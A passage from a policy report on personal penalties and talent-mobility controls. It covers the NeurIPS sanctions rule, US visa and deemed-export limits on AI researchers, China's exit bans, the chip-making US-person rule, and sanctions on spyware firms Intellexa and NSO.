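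Managers may respond to personal duties by becoming too cautious or by demanding higher pay for the risk. The duties also apply only to companies that operate openly under the regulator's authority. They would give the head of safety at a large AI company a strong reason to delay a dangerous release, but would not deter a vendor that hides behind front companies.

### The NeurIPS rule on sanctioned institutions

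AI research has no licensing body, so academic conferences are among the few organisations that can exclude people from it. NeurIPS, one of the most important, received more than 21,500 papers in 2025. On 23 March 2026 its organisers published a handbook that barred submissions from institutions under US sanctions and linked to a search tool run by the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that the tool covered more restrictions than the conference had to follow. The tool's results included Chinese companies such as Huawei, which is on a list that bars Americans from investing in it but not from publishing its papers.

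Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that senior researchers resigned from their roles at the conference and that the China Computer Federation urged its members to disengage. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reports that China's largest federation of scientists and engineers announced a boycott. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no link to a listed institution, refused to review papers.

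The organisers apologised on 27 March, four days after publishing the rule. NeurIPS's *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026) blames a miscommunication with the foundation's lawyers and says that the corrected policy matches those of other international conferences. The foundation still has to follow US sanctions law. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) describes a backlash in Chinese universities that continued into April.

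Like other controls on whole organisations, the rule did not distinguish between a Huawei researcher who studied medical images and one who built surveillance tools. It also hurt the conference, which needs Chinese authors and reviewers. Excluding one named researcher for proven misconduct would be much less likely to provoke a national boycott.

NeurIPS already has penalties of that kind. Its handbook, NeurIPS (2026), lets organisers punish people who collude over reviews by rejecting their papers, informing their employers, passing their names to other conferences and excluding them in future. The conference applies similar penalties to breaches of its ethics code, and refuses research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal. These threats matter to academics who need to publish, but not to spyware engineers whose work is secret and who therefore have no papers to submit.

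## Controls on where researchers may work and travel

Governments can restrict where researchers study, work and travel, even if those researchers hold no licence and never submit a paper. Talent-mobility policy covers both these restrictions and the incentives that draw researchers from one country or employer to another. A government can keep foreign researchers out, keep its own researchers in, forbid particular work, or offer people something better than a job in a hostile programme.

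Some of these measures depend on what a person has done and others on their passport.

| Measure | Approach | Who it covers | How a person can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 | Keeping out | Chinese graduate students with past ties to certain institutions | By having studied elsewhere |
| Deemed-export rules | Keeping out of certain work | Foreign staff, by nationality | By becoming a US permanent resident |
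| UN bans on Iranian nuclear scientists | Keeping out | Named people, for their conduct | By leaving the programme, in principle |
| China's exit limits | Keeping in | People whose work the state considers important, and suspected offenders | By emigrating early or doing less important work |
| US-person rule on chips | Forbidding work | US citizens, residents and companies that help certain Chinese factories | By declining the work |
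| Science centres for Soviet weapons scientists | Offering an alternative | People with past weapons work | It is a benefit |

### Chinese graduate students

President Trump signed Proclamation 10043 in May 2020, and the Biden administration kept it. It bars Chinese citizens from graduate study or research in the United States if they have had ties to an institution that "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion strategy, which aims to put civilian technology to military use. Trump argued in the proclamation that Beijing uses some graduate students to collect American intellectual property and could easily exploit those with links to its army.

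The proclamation does not name the institutions or fields of study it covers. CSET assumed that officials would apply it to 11 universities on the Entity List and to every field of science and engineering, and estimated with low confidence that it would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. That is 16 to 27 per cent of the Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in those fields.

The recorded numbers of refusals are lower. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, consular officers refused 1,964 visas under the proclamation in fiscal year 2021, equal to about 2 per cent of the visas they issued to Chinese students. For later years, the State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities* gives only a total for all proclamations that suspend the entry of a class of foreigners, which was 1,764 temporary visas in 2022, 1,209 in 2023 and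 1,102 in 2024. The number refused under Proclamation 10043 can be no higher than these totals, but the totals leave out students who expected a refusal and never applied.

Consular officers can also refuse a visa to anyone, whatever their nationality, who they reasonably believe is coming to spy or to transfer technology illegally. In 2024 they found 136 applicants for temporary visas ineligible on this ground, about an eighth of the number they refused under proclamations.

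Officers refused some visas under the proclamation on slight grounds. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily obtained a refusal sheet that gave attendance at Harbin Institute of Technology as the only reason. A graduate of the same university said that officers had twice refused him a visa as a student's dependant, although he did not intend to study. The PIE News, which covers international education, describes an AI doctoral student who visited her family in China, could not get a visa to return and had to continue her course remotely.

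These people cannot change where they studied, so the proclamation, like a ban on a nationality, gives them no reason to avoid military work. It could influence eighteen-year-olds who are still choosing a university, so the listed universities could lose some good applicants.

The best study of the wider effect on research, *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024), covers the years just before the proclamation. It uses CVs and publication records to compare ethnically Chinese researchers with others as tensions between the United States and China rose. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 15 per cent less likely to attend an American PhD programme, and those who did became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States fell by 8 to 11 per cent, while researchers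 in China had no such decline. Flynn and colleagues conclude that formal policy cannot explain all of these changes and that perceived hostility drove people away.

If they are right, a count of refused visas leaves out much of the effect. In 2025 the administration tried to stop Harvard from enrolling any foreign students, but a judge blocked it. Caixin Global's *US Visa Curbs Leave Chinese Students in Limbo* (2025) reports that universities were advising Chinese students not to travel unless they had to, in case they could not get back in.

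### Foreign staff at AI labs

A foreign researcher who gets a visa may still be barred from some of the work. Under US law, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The employer must apply for a separate licence for each such employee, attach a résumé, and keep the person away from the controlled work until it is granted. Exceptions cover many citizens of partner countries but not Chinese citizens. The government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals when the technology is military.

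Chip makers and defence contractors have worked under these rules for decades, largely by controlling who can open which files. AI labs find this harder because a model can generate controlled information on demand. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* gives the example of an employee who tests whether an unreleased model could help someone build a chemical weapon. The test may produce information that the employee is not allowed to see.

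In 2026 Trump administration officials considered barring foreign staff at American labs from the most advanced models. They left the idea out of an executive order in June because industry objected, but later that month a Commerce Department order briefly cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's models. A national security memorandum, also issued in June, instead offered AI companies help with vetting their staff.

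A general ban would affect a large share of the field. An article in Just Security cites a CSET estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It proposes checks that depend on each employee's access. Most staff would need only a check of their legal status and a search of sanctions lists. People who test unreleased models for weapons or hacking skills would also answer questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would face the most thorough checks.

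Just Security takes its questions about contacts from a US arms-export rule for foreign companies. Under that rule, nationality alone doesn't disqualify an employee, and the employer looks for frequent travel to certain countries, business ties there or continuing contact with their citizens. This comes closer to judging conduct than screening by nationality does, but a researcher who visits her parents in Wuhan every year would still attract attention despite having done nothing wrong. Screening can also miss people who do break the law. The L3Harris executive who sold exploits to a Russian broker was Australian, and rules that relax checks for allied citizens would have given his employer little reason to look at him.

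Employment law also complicates vetting. Most of the leading labs are in California, where an employer that commissions a background investigation must tell the candidate and let them request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that companies may therefore avoid checks for foreign influence, because they do not want to give a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and send the lab only a recommendation. That would protect sources, but it would also make it hard for an employee who lost access by mistake to find out why.

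### Named scientists in Iran's nuclear programme

In 2006 the UN Security Council began listing individuals for their role in Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. It froze their assets and told governments to report their travel. In 2008 it ordered governments to keep some of them out, and in 2010 it extended that ban to everyone on the list, which came to include about 40 people. Many were officials or military commanders rather than scientists.

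Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, a physicist sanctioned by the UN Security Council in 2007, became head of Iran's atomic energy agency in 2011. That September he travelled to Vienna to address the annual conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The travel bans allowed exceptions, and Iran's government employed and promoted him. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in 2015, but by then sanctions on its oil and banks were doing far more damage than the travel bans, so the change can't be credited to the bans.

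Restrictions on named people did not affect other Iranian physicists. A broader US law denies visas to Iranian citizens who want to study for careers in their country's energy or nuclear sectors. Officers applied it to 107 visa applicants in fiscal 2022, 140 in 2023 and 80 in 2024. The law depends on what students plan to do, and they can easily lie about that.

### China's limits on leaving

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, university researchers and staff of state-owned companies. In early 2025 its authorities reportedly began advising leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The limits have since become much stricter.

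Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (May 2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. The sources did not specify how widely the limits applied or which jobs they covered, according to the Australian Computer Society's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*.

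Since September, according to Bloomberg's sources, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives have also needed Beijing's approval for even a short trip, and the government plans to add more people to its list. A founder who travels alone therefore leaves behind relatives who cannot easily follow. The sources link officials' concern partly to Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese-founded AI company Manus, which Beijing forced Meta to undo.

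A published rule that took effect on 15 September 2026 allows exit bans on people whom officials suspect of breaking the rules on exports or technology sales and so putting the country's industry or technology at risk, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). Unlike the approval system, which restricts people because they are skilled, this rule is written to target conduct, but suspicion is enough to trigger it. Ordinary people and foreign companies reacted with alarm. A Beijing resident said he had felt no panic until posts warning about the date filled his social media. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) describes unease among foreign firms and investors, whose engineers and founders could be prevented from leaving.

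The limits may keep current specialists in China but drive away some of the next generation. Bloomberg concludes that ambitious researchers may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving before they become important. The limits also make American visa bans less effective, because a DeepSeek engineer who doesn't expect Beijing to let him travel loses little if Washington bars him too.

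### The US-person rule on chip-making

The rule that Americans need a licence to support advanced chip production in China took effect on 12 October 2022, five days after the Commerce Department announced it. Earlier rules of this kind had covered work on weapons such as nuclear and chemical arms, according to Pandaily's *Chinese-American Executives of Chinese Semiconductor Makers Face Challenges Amid Restrictions from U.S*. The 2022 rule covered US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, including people who had trained in Silicon Valley, become American citizens and returned to China to run companies.

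Staff withdrew within days. Engineers from the American equipment makers KLA and Lam Research and from Japan's Tokyo Electron began leaving Chinese factories over a single weekend, Asia Times reported. The Beijing toolmaker Naura and the Dutch company ASML suspended their American employees from the affected work. Semiconductor Digest reported resignations, some by senior managers, at the memory-chip makers YMTC and CXMT and at two other Chinese firms. YMTC asked American citizens and green-card holders to leave, according to TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working for Chinese semiconductor*. The US government later allowed some Americans to continue this work.

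The Americans left quickly because a wilful breach of US export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, and offenders would have been easy to find. Chinese listed companies publish the nationality of their senior managers, and it was widely known where the engineers worked. By contrast, spyware vendors hide their staff, so their employees are much less likely to be detected. Companies also had reason to send people home, because an equipment maker that let its American engineers stay could have broken the law itself.

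Senior executives found it harder to leave. The trade publication Evertiq cites an estimate of 43 American executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. One was Gerald Yin, the founder of the toolmaker AMEC, where at least six other senior managers and engineers were also Chinese Americans. Hundreds of people might have to choose between their citizenship and their job, according to *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms* (Gordon, 2022). Chip executives told Pandaily that few could give up their citizenship overnight, because many had families and property in the United States.

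Yin kept his job. AMEC's 2024 annual report listed him as a Chinese citizen, where earlier reports had listed him as American. Someone in his position could escape the rule by giving up American citizenship, and Yin, the founder of a large company, evidently valued the company more. Engineers with mortgages in California mostly kept their citizenship and gave up their jobs.

The effect on Chinese firms is harder to measure. Sixth Tone quotes a chip-design executive who expected key technical experts at AMEC, CXMT and the chip maker SMIC to leave. RSIS (2022), a Singapore research institute, noted that an industry paper had already projected a shortage of about 250,000 specialists and warned that the departures might be permanent. These were forecasts from the first weeks. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, so the loss of American staff did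 not stop advanced production. The departures may have made production slower or more expensive, but the same rules also cut off American equipment (Covington, *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing*, 2022), and nobody has cleanly separated the two effects.

The rule deterred its targets very well but did not stop the work. It applied only to people with American legal status, so a Chinese firm could replace them with Chinese citizens or with engineers from Taiwan, Japan or South Korea.

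### Paying weapons scientists to do something else

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of weapons scientists lost much of their pay. Western governments feared that some would sell their knowledge to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. Threats would have done little to deter people who had so little to lose, so the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a science centre in Moscow that paid the scientists to do peaceful research. A second centre opened in Ukraine.

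GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the centres worked. Scientists proposed projects, their own government approved them, and American officials checked that at least half of each team had senior weapons experience. The centres paid scientists straight into their bank accounts. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. By 2001 the United States had funded 590 projects that employed about 9,700 senior scientists.

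About 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects in 2000. Officials estimated that there were between 30,000 and 75,000 such scientists when the Soviet Union collapsed, so the programme reached between 9 and 22 per cent of them that year. Three-quarters of the participants worked on the projects for four and a half months or less, earning roughly $2,000 a year at most. American auditors could not see what they did the rest of the time. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defence ministry never proposed a project, so the programme missed some of the people who most worried American officials.

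The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) concluded that the Moscow centre had a positive effect on international security. But the National Academies evaluation noted that most of the scientists still had jobs at weapons institutes and might be doing weapons work as well. Neither assessment could show how many would have sold their knowledge without the centre's money.

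A parallel programme at the US Energy Department fared worse. The department claimed to have engaged nearly 17,000 scientists by 2007, but when GAO examined 97 of its projects, more than half of the roughly 6,450 participants claimed no weapons experience. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep young scientists who might otherwise have emigrated. The programme was therefore helping to staff the institutes it was meant to draw people away from. According to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008), the agency in charge accepted several of GAO's recommendations but disputed its overall conclusion.

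A fund for spyware engineers who quit would face the same problem. It would have to pay people for having worked at a vendor, and some would see the payment as one more benefit of the job. Raising pay for all security researchers would avoid this but, as in the earlier example, would cost much more.

Offering scientists fast visas is cheaper. In 1992 Congress set aside 750 immigrant visas for former Soviet scientists with weapons-related or other advanced skills and let them apply without a job offer. It later renewed the scheme and raised the limit to 950, enough for between 1 and 3 per cent of the senior weapons scientists. In 2022 the Biden administration asked Congress to waive the employer sponsorship requirement for Russians with advanced science degrees, but it did not agree.

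A visa takes a researcher out of a hostile programme entirely, which part-time research in Moscow did not do. But the host country must accept people whose pasts alarm security officials. Proclamation 10043, for example, keeps out a Harbin graduate who wants to leave a Chinese military laboratory for an American university.

### Where Chinese-born AI researchers work

Most Chinese AI researchers who had already settled in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 researchers who had earned undergraduate degrees in China, worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS conference. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

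A growing share of younger researchers in China never leave. The Economist examined a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. Of the authors with first degrees from China, 68 per cent had stayed there, compared with about a third in 2019. About 37 per cent of all authors worked for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones. This count probably overstates China's lead, because Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion while the leading American labs publish less and less.

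American visa policy explains only part of this change. Chinese universities and companies have improved greatly, and the share of Chinese researchers staying at home had already reached 58 per cent by 2022. Researchers who had moved back told The Economist that jobs, interesting work and family now outweighed America's advantages. Visa trouble and suspicion make that choice easier. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its researchers' ties to China.

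Supporters of exclusion can point to the few researchers who go home. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are now among the best that anyone can download, and American start-ups build on them. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, studied the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's main papers and found that 80 had worked or studied in the United States. Those 80 were the most cited group. The study presents this as a failure to retain talent, and most of those who trained in America did return. But a Chinese company's researchers are mostly people who ended up in China, so the Carnegie Endowment's figures are a better guide to how often researchers go back.

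If the United States had refused all 100 researchers in the Carnegie sample, China would have had ten fewer American-trained researchers, and the United States would have lost 87 researchers. On those numbers, exclusion is worthwhile only if each person who returns does more than 8.7 times as much harm as each person who stays does good. Students from military universities may return more often, and some might steal technology before they leave, which would lower that figure. But a refused student doesn't stop working on AI. More than half of the DeepSeek authors whose careers Hoover could trace had never worked or studied outside China.

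The security case for restrictions is much stronger in the few jobs that give access to model weights or weapons-related tests than in doctoral study. One dishonest employee in such a job could do harm that hundreds of loyal colleagues would not offset, and a lab can check a few dozen people individually. Most doctoral students will publish what they learn, so a ban mainly affects which country they publish it from.

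## Evidence from commercial spyware

Commercial spyware is the closest thing to a test of whether personal penalties deter people from building and selling dangerous software. Only a few dozen firms sell tools that can take over a modern phone, and journalists and researchers have named many of the people who run these firms. In some cases governments have punished the firm, and in others its executives. Researchers also track the spyware itself, so they can check whether customers kept using it after a government acted.

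The United States has treated the two best-known spyware vendors differently. Its public penalties against NSO Group, the Israeli firm that makes Pegasus, have targeted only the company. With Intellexa, which makes Predator, it first penalized the companies and then sanctioned the people behind them.

### From the companies to the executives

Tal Dilian founded Intellexa in 2019 as a marketing label for firms in several countries. *Markets matter* (2024), a study by the Washington think tank Atlantic Council, describes the group as a complex web of holding companies and vendors. On 18 July 2023 the US Commerce Department put four of these firms on the Entity List: a Greek software company, an Irish reseller, and the Hungarian and North Macedonian companies that had developed Predator. The department left out Thalestris, an Irish company that held the rights to distribute Predator and managed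 the group's money.

Because the Entity List restricts only what a firm can buy from America, it does little to stop an unlisted affiliate from selling a finished product. In September 2023, two months after Intellexa was listed, a company called PULSE FZCO shipped goods worth about $113,500 to a mobile-services firm in the Philippines. Recorded Future believes PULSE FZCO belonged to Intellexa's wider network.

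On 5 March 2024 the U.S. Treasury froze the assets of Dilian, his business partner Sara Hamou, the four listed firms and Thalestris. Its announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Members of the Intellexa Commercial Spyware Consortium* (2024), calls Dilian the architect of the group's spyware and describes Hamou as a specialist in offshore companies who rented the Greek office and held leadership posts in three of the firms.

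The United States had never before used an asset freeze against a spyware vendor. An Israeli industry source told the newspaper Haaretz that Washington had shown it could reach vendors even in Europe or the Persian Gulf, according to Reader Supported News' *US Sanctions Former Israeli Intel Officer Behind Spyware Firms*. General deterrence requires others in the trade to learn that they could be sanctioned too, and the source's comment suggests that at least one person did.

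Intellexa's business continued after the March 2024 sanctions. In May someone used Predator to hack the phone of Teixeira Cândido, an Angolan journalist and former head of the country's journalists' union, ICIJ reports. On 16 September the Treasury sanctioned five more people and the Aliada Group, a company in the British Virgin Islands. Aliada had handled tens of millions of dollars for Intellexa, according to Nextgov's *US levies more sanctions on members of global spyware vendor nexus* (2024). Officials said then that the consortium had continued to sell spyware since March, according to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*.

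In 14 months the US government went from targeting the companies to targeting the founder, and then the people who handled contracts and payments. This was close to the whole-network approach recommended by experts The Sentry interviewed. By the end of 2024 seven people were on the list, and none was an ordinary engineer.

### Counting Predator's servers

Nobody outside the customer governments knows how many phones Predator has infected. Recorded Future looks instead for the computers that deliver the spyware and carry stolen data back to the customer. Recorded Future's *Predator Still Active, with New Client and Corporate Links Identified* (2025) describes five layers:

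1. Public servers, which the target's phone contacts. Their domain names used to imitate local news sites.
2. A rented server that relays the traffic and hides where it is going.
3. A second relay.
4. An internet address inside the customer's own country, which the researchers believe the customer controls.
5. A central set of servers whose role is unclear. The researchers link it to a Czech company.

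The first three layers communicate through the same unusual port, a numbered channel for network traffic, so researchers who find one server can use the port to find the next. In every case that Recorded Future analysed, the first-layer servers and the relay behind them appeared to serve a single customer. Counting separate chains therefore gives a rough estimate of how many governments use Predator.

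Predator activity fell in 2024. Recorded Future calls the fall "sharp" in one report and "significant" in another, words that cannot be converted to a percentage. The fall did not last. Recorded Future's *Predator Spyware Infrastructure Returns Following Exposure and Sanctions* (2024) describes new servers that September linked to customers in Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with an extra layer to disguise them. By June 2025, the researchers had also found a customer in Mozambique that had become active in the first half of 2024, at about the time of the first personal sanctions.

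The closest thing to a count of customers who stopped using the spyware comes from December 2025, when Recorded Future examined traffic to the fifth layer. Customers in Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan, Angola and Mongolia were still in contact with it. Those in Egypt, Trinidad and Tobago, and Botswana had stopped contacting it in March, May and June of that year, respectively. This suggests that three of the seven had stopped using the spyware or had moved to servers the researchers could not see.

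### Why the causes cannot be separated

The count of governments using Predator depends on the share of them that researchers can detect. Suppose 20 governments use Predator and the researchers detect 60 per cent of them, or 12. The count would drop to six if ten governments cancelled their contracts and detection stayed at 60 per cent, or if all 20 remained customers but the operators disguised their servers better and detection fell to 30 per cent.

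Spyware operators replaced recognisable domain names with ones made from random pairs of English words and put servers behind Cloudflare, a service that hides a website's real address. Recorded Future had expected such changes after it and others published descriptions of the network. Publishing such descriptions therefore exposes customers but also makes later counts of them less reliable.

Public reporting on Predator also overlapped with the sanctions. Recorded Future began publishing on Predator in March 2024, the month of the first personal sanctions. It reported on the Congolese customer on 5 September, and the Treasury announced a second round of sanctions on 16 September. The Congolese operation stopped about two weeks after the report, within days of the new sanctions. Recorded Future attributes the stop to its report, but the sanctions would explain the timing just as well.

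Another small group of servers, possibly in Eastern Europe, went offline in November 2024. Recorded Future suggests the September sanctions as a cause but adds that the servers may only have been a test system. The three customers that became inactive in 2025 did so six to nine months after the last sanctions, with no obvious trigger.

Exposure and sanctions together probably disrupted Predator for some months in 2024 and may have reduced its customer base afterwards. The server data don't separate the effect of listing people from that of listing companies, which had happened only eight months earlier.

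### The findings of December 2025

On 3 and 4 December 2025, Recorded Future, Google and Amnesty International published coordinated findings on Intellexa. Google judged that the company was "evading restrictions and thriving", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator* (2025). Google warned everyone it knew Intellexa's customers had targeted since 2023, several hundred account holders in countries including Pakistan, Egypt and Saudi Arabia.

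Google's assessment sounds more pessimistic than Recorded Future's, which was that activity had probably slowed, but the two companies measured different things. Google counts exploits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified* reports that Google attributes to Intellexa at least 15 of the 70 zero-day exploits its threat researchers have documented since 2021. That total includes exploits from about three years before the first personal sanctions, so it shows that Intellexa is a major user of exploits but not whether its pace changed.

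Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025 a human rights lawyer in Pakistan's Balochistan province received a WhatsApp message with a link that Amnesty identified as a Predator attack. It was the first reported evidence of Predator in Pakistan, and it came more than a year after the Treasury sanctioned Dilian.

Amnesty also analysed documents and videos leaked from Intellexa. In a training video from mid-2023, an instructor uses ordinary remote-access software to open a customer's live system. When a staff member asks whether it is a test system, the instructor says it is a customer's. At least ten customers appear on the screen under code names such as Eagle and Falcon. The logs include a failed attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan.

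Spyware firms usually say that they cannot see what their customers do. NSO told the EU's data protection supervisor in 2023 that it does not operate Pegasus and has no access to the data collected. Amnesty notes that a vendor directly involved in operating its product could become liable for misuse. A lawyer for Dilian said that he had neither committed a crime nor operated any cyber system in Greece or elsewhere.

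The video also bears on whom a government may fairly name. The seven sanctioned people ran the business or its finances. If support staff could watch an infection attempt live, some of them knew a good deal about how customers used the product and could not claim they had only written code. They could still have known about a hack without knowing that the target was a journalist.

Leaks also make detection more likely. One leaked document, from 2020, lists file names and settings that Predator left on a phone, which match the samples that the Citizen Lab found in an attack on Egyptian exiles and others. The phone of the Greek journalist Thanasis Koukakis showed the same traces as an infected phone in Egypt. Tracing the spyware to its vendor, one of the steps between an infection and a penalty, had been uncertain until the vendor's own documents confirmed the link.

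Sanctions may have contributed to such exposure. Recorded Future argues that sanctioned firms struggle to get technology and technical support, which can push staff towards personal devices and informal channels that are easier to penetrate. Its researchers partly identified four people who appear to have worked for Intellexa, three in Greece and one in North Macedonia. The one in North Macedonia, a software developer, later took a job at another European cybersecurity firm, so working for Intellexa does not seem to have done much harm to the job prospects of an engineer at that level.

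### Three names come off the list

On 30 December 2025, four weeks after these findings, the Treasury removed three of the seven people from its sanctions list. Insurance Journal's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2026) describes their roles as the Treasury had set them out in 2024:

- Sara Hamou was the specialist in offshore companies.
- Andrea Gambazzi owned the company that held the rights to distribute Predator.
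- Merom Harpaz was a top executive of the consortium.

The Treasury said the three had petitioned for removal in the normal way and had each "demonstrated measures to separate themselves from the Intellexa Consortium", but it did not describe those measures. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab called the decision "puzzling". Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, told The Record that the public should see the evidence that the three had left.

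Five Democratic senators objected to the delistings on 13 February 2026 in a letter published by the Office of Senator Bennet (2026). Committee staff from both parties had asked on 10 December 2025 for a briefing on how the government was countering Intellexa's evasion of sanctions. They got no briefing, and the Treasury delisted the three individuals 20 days after the request. The senators cited a law that commits the United States to act against the leaders of spyware firms as well as the firms themselves. They asked for an explanation by 27 February, the day after the court in Athens convicted Hamou.

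The case that personal sanctions succeeded here is better than the critics allow. If three of seven people left a spyware business within 22 months of being listed, that is 43 per cent, compared with a 10 per cent success rate for UN sanctions meant to coerce.

Hamou's conviction is consistent with the Treasury's decision, because the court convicted her over hacking that came to light in 2022, while the Treasury considered whether she was still involved in 2025. ICIJ reports that she has founded a skincare company in Portugal, which would fit a change of career, but also that several executives linked to Intellexa have set up businesses there.

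The weakness is that nobody outside the Treasury can check whether someone has really left the business. Someone who arranges offshore companies for a living is well placed to leave only on paper. Gambazzi could separate himself from the distribution rights only by giving up or transferring his company, and the Treasury did not say in its statement who controls the rights now. Three months later, it published guidance on sham transfers by people under sanctions.

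The Predator business also continued after the three supposedly left. Their departure, if real, may help explain why activity slowed in 2025. If they did not leave, the Treasury rewarded them for pretending to.

The next spyware executive on the list cannot tell from this whether people get removed by resigning or by finding good lawyers and political contacts. The Treasury could have made this clear by publishing a short summary of the steps each person took, with private details removed.

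### What the Athens trial adds

The convictions still affect people whom the US has removed from its sanctions list. Hamou is no longer on the list but still has an eight-year sentence to appeal, which the Treasury cannot lift. Dilian told ICIJ that the verdict was "fundamentally irreconcilable with the evidentiary record" and that he would appeal. The court agreed to send the trial record to prosecutors, who could investigate further offences by the four defendants and others. The trial prosecutor thought the evidence justified investigating espionage charges.

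The verdict is still a weak deterrent, though. The sentences remained suspended in November 2026, so none of the four had gone to prison for an affair that became public in 2022. Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, calls the verdict the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe and finds that it remains an exception. In Spain and Hungary, state secrecy keeps victims from learning who spied on them, and in Poland, criminal investigations are moving slowly.

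One of the Polish victims, Krzysztof Brejza, was running the opposition's election campaign when someone infected his phone with Pegasus at the request of the state's anti-corruption bureau. He says the operators took 85,000 messages covering ten years and that national television broadcast altered versions of them.

When officials can order such surveillance with impunity, interior ministries keep buying spyware, and vendors can use the money to pay staff and middlemen to accept the risk of sanctions. Sophie in 't Veld, who led the European Parliament's inquiry into spyware, told Rijtano that national governments feel "safe, untouchable". In 2023 Parliament recommended a fund for victims' legal costs and an independent laboratory to examine their phones, which would have raised the chance of detecting both deployers and vendors. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the inquiry, says neither the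 Commission nor the member states have acted on the recommendations.

### NSO Group, punished as a company

The Commerce Department put NSO on the Entity List in November 2021, months after an international team of journalists revealed that governments had used its Pegasus spyware against activists, politicians and reporters. WhatsApp had already sued NSO in California in 2019, accusing it of using the messaging service to attack about 1,400 phones. Court filings later showed that NSO kept using WhatsApp to install Pegasus for months after the lawsuit began.

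In December 2024 a judge found NSO liable, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages. In October the judge cut that to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO had argued that such an order could put it out of business, so the ban on a product feature was a bigger threat to the firm than the remaining damages.

NSO lost most of its value between 2019 and 2025. Investors valued it at about $1 billion in a 2019 buyout, and in October 2025 NSO confirmed that a group of American investors had bought control for a reported tens of millions of dollars. The Entity List, the lawsuits, heavy debts and bad publicity all contributed, but as with Predator, it is hard to tell how much each mattered. The owners plainly lost money, but the firm still exists. Recorded Future sees such purchases as part of a pattern in which sanctioned firms seek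 legitimacy and access to Western markets.

The personal consequences were milder. Shalev Hulio, a co-founder, stepped down as NSO's chief executive in 2022 and helped to found Dream, which sells cyber defence to governments. Investors valued Dream at $1.1 billion in 2025. His move is a good outcome for a government that wants talented people to leave the spyware trade for defensive work, even though he appears to have escaped punishment.

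Penalties on the company could hurt NSO more easily than Intellexa. NSO had a recognised headquarters, lenders who watched its credit rating, and lawyers who appeared in an American court, while Intellexa spread its contracts, rights and payments across companies that it could replace. Penalising a company works when the business depends on keeping that company. Individuals are therefore the more stable target in Intellexa's case, as they are with ransomware gangs. Recorded Future observes that the same core of individuals and facilitators keeps reappearing in new spyware companies.

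### A broker in Russia and an insider in America

Spyware vendors need a steady supply of exploits, and may buy some from brokers. A set that works on the latest iPhones can cost millions of dollars. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, has offered up to $20 million for tools to break into iPhones and Android phones, and says it serves only Russian customers. Its best-documented supplier was Peter Williams, an Australian who ran Trenchant, the L3Harris division that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies.

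Between 2022 and 2025 Williams stole at least eight of Trenchant's tools and sold them to the broker, which paid him about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency. Prosecutors put his employer's loss at $35 million. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

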